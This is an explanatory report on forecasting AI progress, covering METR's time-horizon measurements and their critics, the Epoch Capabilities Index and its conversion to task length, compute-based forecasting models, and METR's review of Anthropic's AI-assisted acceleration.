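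An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, and Kwa and colleagues accept that this is technically possible. They expect training on agent tasks, and eventually the automation of AI research, to speed up the trend, while slower growth in compute could hold it back.

Because there are so few leading models and the intervals are so wide, a line with a bend and a gently rising curve fit the data about equally well. They differ noticeably only at longer horizons, where METR's measurements are least reliable. The same data can therefore support a forecast of 2027 or one several years later, depending on why the forecaster believes models are improving.

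### Whether human time measures difficulty

The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, which is true on average. In the 2025 study, the time a task took people explained about four fifths of the variation in how often models passed it. But the tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, and almost any measure of difficulty would distinguish naming a shell script from a day of engineering.

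Kwa and colleagues report that tasks that take people the same amount of time vary widely in how hard they are for models, so human time predicts difficulty much less well among tasks of similar length. Opus 4.6 always passed some tasks that take a person eight hours but always failed another public task in the suite, on local research.

Psychologists who design exams usually use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question from people's answers. Applied to models, it would rate a task as hard if models fail it, however long it takes humans. Kwa and colleagues adapted their formula from this theory but kept human time as the measure of difficulty. Difficulty estimated from models' results would probably predict those results better, but a forecaster would have to report points on a scale, which a manager couldn't interpret, instead of a unit that at least sounds meaningful,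 such as a week of work.

The meaning of a week-long horizon also depends on who would take a week to do the task. METR gave some of its own software changes to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates matched what METR would expect from the contractors' times but were lower than the maintainers' times implied. If the same ratio held generally, a 12-hour horizon based on contractors' times would be 40 minutes to 2.4 hours based on maintainers' times. The shorter figure is more relevant to a company deciding whether to replace an experienced employee.

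In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin calls the people METR timed an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers, and says METR has been less open about this than about its unrealistic tasks. Most of those in the 2025 study had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If they work faster than typical professionals, METR's tasks would take an ordinary worker longer than it reports, and its horizons for the models are too short. Unfamiliarity with the project has the opposite effect, because it slows people down and makes the horizons too long.

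Failed attempts are another source of bias. In the 2025 study, 286 of 558 human attempts on tasks of a minute or longer succeeded, and METR based each task's length on the successful ones. People who gave up, or who would have needed much longer, don't count towards the average, so the hardest tasks may look shorter than they are. The 50% threshold is also less lenient than it seems, since skilled people succeeded at about the same rate.

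METR's best reply to all these objections is that the problems they raise affect how long the horizons are more than how fast they grow. If contractors always take ten times as long as maintainers, using maintainers' times instead delays every milestone by 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the latest rate. The delay is constant only if the ratio is the same for short and long tasks. Familiarity may matter more on long projects, where a newcomer has to understand much more before changing anything, and METR hasn't timed enough people on long tasks to find out.

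### Cleaner tasks than real work

Witkin mainly objects that many of METR's tasks are extremely unrealistic, so we can learn "almost nothing" from the chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He takes much of his evidence from Kwa and colleagues, who list how their tasks differ from ordinary jobs. A computer can score every task, which rules out most work that requires judgement about what a good result would be. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and few tasks penalise a single mistake.

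Lee adds that in real workplaces one task often depends on others, goals change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. He expects these complications to matter more as AI models improve.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect by scoring their tasks of a minute or longer on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel or takes place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but improved at similar rates on both. This suggests that messiness delays a given level of performance without slowing progress. However, even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, so progress could still be slower on work that a computer can't score.

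Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to open-source software, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The 70-day figure may be too short. They suspect that the time estimates for the easiest repairs are too low, because the annotators assumed an engineer who already knew the code. This would understate the horizons of the weaker models and make the trend look steeper than it was.

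AI capability may be growing fastest on the tasks that METR can test most easily. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which developers can calculate automatically by running a program's tests or checking a proof. METR also needs automatic checks to score its tasks. Progress on those tasks could therefore outpace progress on work where success is vague or takes months to confirm, such as choosing a research direction.

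*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, argues that this has already happened, citing figures from inside AI companies. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, but those tasks are far shorter than a week.

The METR staff member who underestimated AI capabilities writes that agents have built a web browser and a C compiler and ported a giant game, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect but were better than a naive reading of the measured horizons would suggest, possibly because the projects had very precise specifications. A single horizon averages over tasks that models do far better than the figure implies and tasks that they do far worse.

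METR has begun to test the second kind directly. In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks to judge how the model might affect AI research. One was a restricted version of a popular AI engineering competition, and another required conceptual reasoning about arguments that people had rated. METR had ten business days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

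The November update also tested models on open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of its own staff's job, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and said the poor results didn't surprise him.

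Models are improving on these tasks as well. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The newer rating seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, but a design may be competent enough to meet METR's standard and still not be worth running.

Two grades given a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and the labels don't show how much the grades differ. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

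## Capability indices built from many benchmarks

Most benchmarks, like METR's suite, soon become too easy, so it is hard to track progress over many years with just one. A capability index combines many benchmarks, so analysts can add harder ones as old ones saturate and compare models that have no benchmark in common. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new results come in.

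*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the index. Most of the team work at Epoch AI, and the others are at Google DeepMind, which paid for the research.

### How the index pools scores

A plain average of benchmark scores would be misleading because models are tested on different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. In an average, a model tested only on hard benchmarks would look worse than a weaker one tested only on easy benchmarks.

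Exam boards solve the same problem with item response theory, which estimates each person's ability together with the difficulty of each question. Ho and colleagues treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a question:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here *C* is the ability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *σ* is the logistic function. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope *α* sets how quickly scores rise with ability, and it is shallow for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions.

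METR's time horizon formula has nearly the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of task length as the difficulty.

Suppose model A has taken only an easy test, model B has taken only a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 2. A third model has taken both and scored 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. Its log odds of success are about +2 and −2. Dividing the difference of 4 by the slope puts the hard test 2 units above the easy one, so if the easy test has a difficulty of 1, the hard one has a difficulty of 3. One score each is then enough to place A and B on the same scale and predict how each would do on the test it hasn't taken.

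| | Easy test (difficulty 1) | Hard test (difficulty 3) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% (measured) | 5% (predicted) | 1.5 |
| Model B | 95% (predicted) | 27% (measured) | 2.5 |

A program fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that make the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to connect one benchmark to another.

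Ordinary item response theory uses a model's results on individual questions. Because those results often aren't public, this method uses the model's average score on each benchmark instead. This makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would double its weight, even though the questions were the same.

### A scale without a natural unit or endpoint

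The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. The data therefore can't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is, so whoever builds the index has to choose both.

Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI's public index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI's abilities. The table compares the two scales, using the public scores that Epoch AI reports.

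| Model | Release | Ho and colleagues' scale | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

If the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor, 0.84 units on the first scale equal 20 points on the second, so one unit equals about 24 points. This conversion gives public index scores of 125 for GPT-4 and 141 for o1, both within about a point of their actual scores.

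Ho and colleagues found that the best score to date had risen by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on the public scale. Epoch AI's page *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, and a later Epoch AI estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year.

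The input link is a straight line through scores plotted against release dates, as in METR's forecasts. The index is fitted without dates or training compute, so its formula doesn't assume steady growth. A line fitted to scores up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores. Every model that advanced the frontier after that was a reasoning model, and the earlier scores couldn't have been used to predict that change.

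The scale also has no upper limit, and because the data come only from AI models, no value on it corresponds to a human expert or an automated research laboratory. Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a score of 3 means. They suggest thinking in terms of jumps between familiar models, and estimate the trend at about one GPT-4.5-to-GPT-5 jump a year. But someone who expects three more such jumps still wouldn't know which jobs the resulting model could do.

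The fit also estimates difficulty poorly for benchmarks that few models can do. Nearly all the scores on them are close to zero, where the logistic curve is flat, so the fit probably overestimates how hard they are. When stronger models start to score points on such a benchmark, the next fit may revise its difficulty and the abilities of models that took it earlier.

A single index score can't describe every ability. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their index scores predict and worse on GeoBench, which tests recognizing places in images. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two components explain most of the variation in benchmark results. One corresponds roughly to the index. He named the other "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

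The single number is still a reasonable summary, accounting for about 81% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. *Frontier Lag* retested two of its hypotheses with an index from another company, Artificial Analysis, and the results were in the same direction.

### From index points to task length

Forecasters usually interpret the index by relating it to METR's time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that tying an abstract ability score to something people understand is an older idea than either measure, and cites the Lexile Framework for reading as an example. According to the paper, Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie the score to an outside quantity, but this makes the score harder to interpret.

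Ho and colleagues made the connection with a regression. They took models that METR had also measured, fitted a straight line from ability to the logarithm of the 50% horizon on about 60% of them, and tested the line on the rest:

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

On the test models, the line explained 85% of the variation in log horizons. Single benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained 75%, and the median for 18 benchmarks was 62%. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, explained 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a METR horizon. SWE-bench Verified, a software test, predicted the horizons worse than guessing their average, which is odd because METR's tasks are also mostly software.

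The 85% is less impressive than it looks because both quantities rise over time, and almost any two measures of AI progress would correlate across models released over several years. A forecaster would learn more from knowing whether a model that scores unusually well for its release date also has an unusually long horizon, but the regression doesn't separate that relationship from the shared trend.

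According to the formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of ability, or about 4.5 points on the public index. Forecasters use a similar rule of thumb of five points per doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months.

The models behind the regression had horizons of a few hours at most. GPT-6 Astra, which scores 17 points above GPT-5, allows a rough test well outside that range. Its score converts to about 3.36 units, which gives a horizon of 42 hours under the formula. That is close to the working week mentioned in The Information's report on the latest models.

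The agreement is partly luck. If the slope were 10% steeper above GPT-5's level, the prediction would be 55 hours, and the reported working week is a round figure from a revised suite.

An estimate from spring 2026 did worse. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, converted the model's gain in index score over Claude Opus 4.6 into 2.86 doublings of time horizon. Applied to METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, this gave Mythos Preview a horizon of 87 hours, while METR's own estimate was roughly 16 hours. METR's suite couldn't measure much beyond 16 hours, so its result doesn't rule out a longer horizon, but 87 hours would be twice the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra, which came out five months later.

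The scores in that calculation came from Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses internal as well as public benchmarks, so a conversion fitted to Epoch AI's data may not hold for them.

The five-point rule is also weaker because the gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons varies. Claude Opus 4.5's gap was about twice as wide as usual, so estimating its 80% horizon from the usual ratio would have given a figure about double the actual one, an error equivalent to five index points or four months of progress.

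Ho and colleagues extended the trend three years, to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, and converted that score into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4, which is 11 weeks counted round the clock but 48 working weeks of 40 hours. In METR's working months, the forecast would be closer to a year of human work than to four months.

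The formula converts METR's one-month threshold to a score of about 176 on the public index. At 15 points a year, the frontier would rise from GPT-6 Astra's score to that level in about seven months, around April 2027, the same month that the latest horizon trend gives. This agreement is weak confirmation because the formula was fitted to METR's horizons. The estimate is also subject to the same doubts about whether METR's tasks resemble real work.

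### Training compute without loss

Ho and colleagues also used the index to connect capability to computing power directly:

**compute → index → time horizon → impact**

For models trained with the same methods and data, they assume that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute *F*:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

The constant *k* is the gain from more compute. The constant *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms, and a developer with a higher *b* needs less compute for the same ability.

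Better algorithms and more compute usually arrive together, so a fit to all models can't separate their effects. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated *k* within three families of Meta's open models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Each family has four models of different sizes trained in the same way. The average *k* was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units, or about 9 points on the public index.

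With *k* fixed, they could calculate *b* for each frontier model and see how it changed. It rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Algorithms would account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 units gained per year. To supply the rest, training compute would have to grow about 4.5 times a year, within the range of four to six that Sarma and colleagues report. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the index would rise by about 7 points a year, half its recent pace.

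The estimate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain because it depends heavily on *k*. If *k* is small, compute explains little of the progress, and the calculation attributes the rest to algorithms.

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7–50 |

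Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also assume that better algorithms help equally at every scale, but lack the data to test this. The formula would not hold for a method that helps little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones.

Forecasting from the capability index has a clear advantage over forecasting from pretraining loss, because benchmark scores also reflect progress from reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning. This is why the index rose 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 while OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed nearly flat.

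But the formula credits all of that progress to *b*. A forecaster who extends *b* is assuming that developers will keep finding improvements as large as the move to reasoning models, and the data can't show whether they will. The evidence for scaling laws for loss is stronger, because it comes from hundreds of controlled training runs, while Ho and colleagues had twelve models in three families.

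### Detecting a change of speed

An index with an arbitrary unit can still show whether progress has sped up, because the unit cancels out when analysts divide the slope of the trend after some date by the slope before it. This comparison assumes that a point means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The logistic formula implies this, but nobody can check it directly.

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether fitting a line with one bend could detect acceleration. When every simulated model began to improve twice as fast, the method detected the change within two to three months at moderate noise. But in simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations and looking for other evidence before accepting them.

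On the real scores, the method estimated that growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. The ratio of 1.95 was just under the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set for an acceleration. METR had found that growth in time horizons sped up by a factor of about 1.75 at about the same time, which makes a spurious result less likely.

Anthropic runs the same kind of test on its own models. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe an internal index, now called the AECI, that covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It shares few scores with Epoch AI's data, so the two scales aren't comparable. After Mythos Preview raised the AECI sharply in spring 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun.

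### METR's review of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published further evidence from an investigation inside Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithms, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees.

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable versions of the method gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic therefore gained about as much on the index in one year as in the previous two.

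METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprising if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The blogger thezvi, who quotes METR's review, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The review was confident that growth in Anthropic's training compute had not accelerated enough to explain the result. Ho and colleagues' formula makes this plausible. With their central figures, a developer would have to increase its training compute more than 80-fold a year, up from 4.5-fold, to advance 1.9 times as fast through compute alone.

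METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate of about 80%, which METR called very uncertain. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without help from AI Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. It had no decisive evidence for the 80%, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees reported being up to 12 times as productive.

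According to METR, most of the benefit came from AI assisting researchers. AI systems had not yet made major contributions to model training on their own, but METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

The ratio could be too high for several reasons. The AECI covers tasks that a computer can check, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. Anthropic may have trained its models too closely to the benchmarks. Its growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate since then look like an acceleration. The last possibility deserves attention because the public frontier shows no such acceleration. The 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra are close to the rate since 2024, whereas a doubling of that rate would have produced nearly 30 points a year. A company catching up with its rivals could accelerate while the frontier advanced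 steadily.

Unreleased models explain part of the difference. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae reports that adding new unreleased models raised the ratio from the 1.7 that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5. But 1.7 is already far above the change in the public index, so most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps Anthropic's slower start or its choice of benchmarks.

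Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information from the review, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions freely and say whether they relied on the missing material, but it admits that the public still has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

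METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. As AI systems take over more research tasks, each generation could speed up the next, and a ratio averaged over a year would then lag behind the current rate. In a separate review published the same day, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

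A forecast depends most on whether the faster rate will last. METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this assessment, which changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information.

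## Tying the time horizon to growth in compute

A line fitted to release dates predicts the same growth in time horizons whether AI companies quadruple their computing budgets next year or freeze them. Compute has grown exponentially for as long as METR's horizons have, and budgets can't grow that fast forever. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) therefore makes the horizon depend on compute instead of the date.

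They estimated OpenAI's R&D compute, meaning the operations it uses for training and experiments but not for serving customers. They based the estimates on OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with some guesswork about chips, prices and how heavily OpenAI used its machines. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons both grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate.

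### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model has two equations. The first makes the horizon *Y* depend only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* times an algorithmic multiplier *A*:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

The second describes how quickly algorithms improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

*E* is the compute used for experiments. The exponent *λ* sets how much additional experiments help, and *β* sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. The equation leaves out researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of compute for experiments limits research more than a shortage of people does.

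If experimental compute grows steadily, *A* soon settles into growing at *λ*/*β* times the same rate. If training and experiments also keep their shares of the total, then

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{compute}$$

Each *g* is a yearly growth rate on a logarithmic scale, and *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. Both growth rates were constant in the historical data, so *ε* must have been constant too, which makes *F* a power law.

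Whitfill and colleagues estimate *ε* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β* at OpenAI. These imply that the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months. If compute only doubles every year, the horizon takes 13.6 months to double.

Two steady trends don't show that one causes the other, since anything else that grew exponentially at OpenAI would fit the horizons equally well. The causal claim comes from the second equation. Ho and colleagues, in their work on the capability index, instead model algorithms as improving with calendar time. By their figures, the horizon would still double about every eight months if training compute stopped growing, whereas under Whitfill and colleagues' equations each doubling would take longer than the last.

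### A test on two model families

If *F* is a power law, models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line when horizon and compute are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Model families trained with different algorithms should have lines with the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes.

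They measured METR horizons only for the Llama models, and less carefully than METR usually does. They inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. After they allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points.

The lines levelled off for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had too little of it for its size. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to work out how much compute an efficiently trained model would have needed to reach the same loss. With that adjustment, the shared slope explained 95%.

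They don't consider this result decisive, because it covers only two families and some of the levelling off remained. It also tests only the first equation. A constant slope within a family is equally compatible with algorithms improving because companies hire more people, so the result doesn't support the assumption that matters most to the forecast.

The slope allows an estimate of algorithmic progress, since any horizon growth that compute doesn't explain must come from *A*. The estimate is a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37.

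### Why a horizon might follow a power law

Several researchers have tried to explain the power law by treating a long task as a chain of steps. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe the simplest version. If a task has *n* independent steps and the agent fails each with probability *e*, its chance of finishing is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The longest task it can finish with probability *q* then has

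$$n \approx \frac{-\ln q}{e}$$

steps. An agent that fails 1% of its steps has an even chance on a chain of about 69, and one that fails 0.5% can manage about 139. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, the horizon rises as a power of compute, and exponential growth in compute produces exponential growth in the horizon.

The chain from compute to time horizon explains the shape of the trend better than its speed. Fogelson and colleagues treat pretraining loss above its floor as the error rate, and calculate that halving it takes roughly 90 times the compute. The corrected Chinchilla constants give nearly 50 times. But the slope from the Llama and Qwen models implies that 4.6 times the compute doubles the horizon. The error rate that limits agents must therefore fall much faster with compute than the loss on single tokens does, perhaps because a step is much longer than a token or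 because later training teaches agents to recover from mistakes.

Toby Ord proposed a closely related model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent faces the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the horizons at every reliability level should grow at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues did find nearly equal doubling times, but their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, a larger gap than the model predicts.

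Later fits suggested that the risk declines as a task goes on, and Ord changed his view. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the risk stays constant during each task. Suppose an agent has a 1% risk of failure per minute on half its tasks and 10% on the rest. It passes 63% of ten-minute tasks. A single constant risk fitted to that result predicts 6% success on one-hour tasks, but the agent passes 27% because it still passes more than half of the easier ones. A horizon curve can't distinguish the two explanations, but repeated runs on the same tasks can.

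In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (2025), Cozmin Ududec of the UK's AI Security Institute drops the assumption that all steps are alike. He adds up the surprisal of each step, which is the negative logarithm of the chance that the agent does the step well enough after succeeding at the earlier ones. Pretraining loss is the average surprisal over tokens. His fit accounted for a pattern that METR's curve had missed, in which groups of models did unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. The fit didn't explain a similar pattern among the tasks, and he presents the work as preliminary.

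Measuring the horizon in human time may also distort the power law. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Constant growth in the horizon therefore doesn't mean constant growth in ability, and a slope measured on weak models may not hold for strong ones.

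### What slower compute growth would delay

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending after 2030 keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate and that the number of operations a dollar buys keeps rising at its historical pace. On these assumptions, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

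| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% | 2 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% | 7 years |

The delay grows with the horizon because only the doublings after the slowdown take longer. A one-month horizon is about two doublings beyond a one-week horizon, so two more years of delay implies that each of those doublings takes about a year and a half. The 80% horizon lags behind the 50% horizon, so more of its growth falls in the slow period.

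The delays could be longer if the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen results is real. When Whitfill and colleagues let *ε* fall as compute grew, the delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. Fogelson and colleagues, however, cite a finding that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones, which could make *ε* rise over time.

### The shift of compute to reinforcement learning

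The forecast started from a seven-month doubling time, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 89 days for models since 2024. In February 2026 some forecasters attributed the faster trend to a change in how companies divide their compute, and they expected that change to end.

Before reasoning models, reinforcement learning used a very small share of training compute, so a company could multiply that share many times without adding much to its total bill. If a company's training compute quadruples every year and reinforcement learning goes from 1% to 50% of it in two years, compute for reinforcement learning grows 28-fold a year. Once reinforcement learning uses half of the training compute, it can grow little faster than the total does.

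By this argument, doubling times should have returned to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, but the gains from the faster period would remain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would be about eleven times longer than if they had doubled every seven months, a lead equal to two years of progress at the old rate.

Epoch AI's findings provide some support for this. The three measures on which it found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. It found none on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had trained less for that format, but it also had only about a year of earlier results, which makes a change harder to detect.

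*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a discussion on LessWrong, combines this argument with slower growth in compute. One estimate credits reinforcement learning with a one-year advance, then accounts for data centres becoming too expensive to keep growing at the old pace. A five-gigawatt campus would cost about $200 billion. On this estimate, models in 2030 to 2032 would have a 50% horizon longer than a month but an 80% horizon shorter than a month.

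### What horizons have done since

Growth in time horizons didn't slow down in 2026. The Information reported a horizon of one working week for GPT-6 Astra, about four times as long as METR's original trend predicted, and the reported doubling time was 3.6 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, already more than the long-run trend implied.

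The argument about reinforcement learning could still be partly right. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi dates the return of OpenAI's pretraining gains to GPT-5.3, in early 2026. Better pretraining may have taken over as the gains from shifting compute ran out. If OpenAI was working through a backlog of pretraining research, as gw suggests, this second source of growth is temporary too. But anyone who predicts a slowdown whenever the current source runs out needs to explain why no other source will replace it.

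The new figures are harder to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' forecast. Their one-month date and the two delays imply a one-week horizon around 2030, but The Information reported one in 2026. Most of that error comes from the starting trend, since their compute slowdown doesn't begin until about 2028. The proportional rule also looks doubtful, because a doubling time of 3.6 months would require R&D compute to grow about 14-fold a year, far faster than the four- to sixfold growth that Sarma and colleagues report for frontier training runs. Either *ε* has increased or algorithms have started to improve faster than the growth in compute predicts.

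The rule could still help forecast what happens after 2028, but a slowdown would now delay the one-month threshold much less because fewer doublings remain. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 and assumes that the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon.

| Time for each doubling | One-month horizon at 50% | One-month horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (recent rate) | April 2027 | Around the start of 2028 |
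| 7 months (return to the old trend) | November 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| 18 months (slow compute growth, starting now) | Late 2029 | Spring 2033 |

The slowest row is pessimistic because it applies the slowdown two years early. The 80% dates are less certain than the 50% dates because the gap between the two horizons varies by model.

### If AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues say that their model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more compute. In their second equation, even unlimited research labour would have no effect. They also consider a version in which labour matters, with a weight of 0.67 against 0.33 for experimental compute, and staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's had. In that version, halving the growth in compute reduces horizon growth by about 45%, so including labour barely changes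 the result.

Using AI systems as researchers would change it more, because better algorithms let more of them run on the same chips. Suppose that AI systems replace the human staff, and that doubling an algorithm's efficiency doubles the number of AI systems the same chips can run. The table applies the estimates above to each case.

| What drives algorithmic progress | Doubling time if compute quadruples each year | Doubling time if compute doubles each year | If compute stays constant |
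|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute only | 7 months | 14 months | Doublings take longer and longer |
| Compute and growing human staff | 9 months | 15 months | About 5 years |
| Compute and AI researchers | 4 months | 7 months | Doublings take longer and longer |

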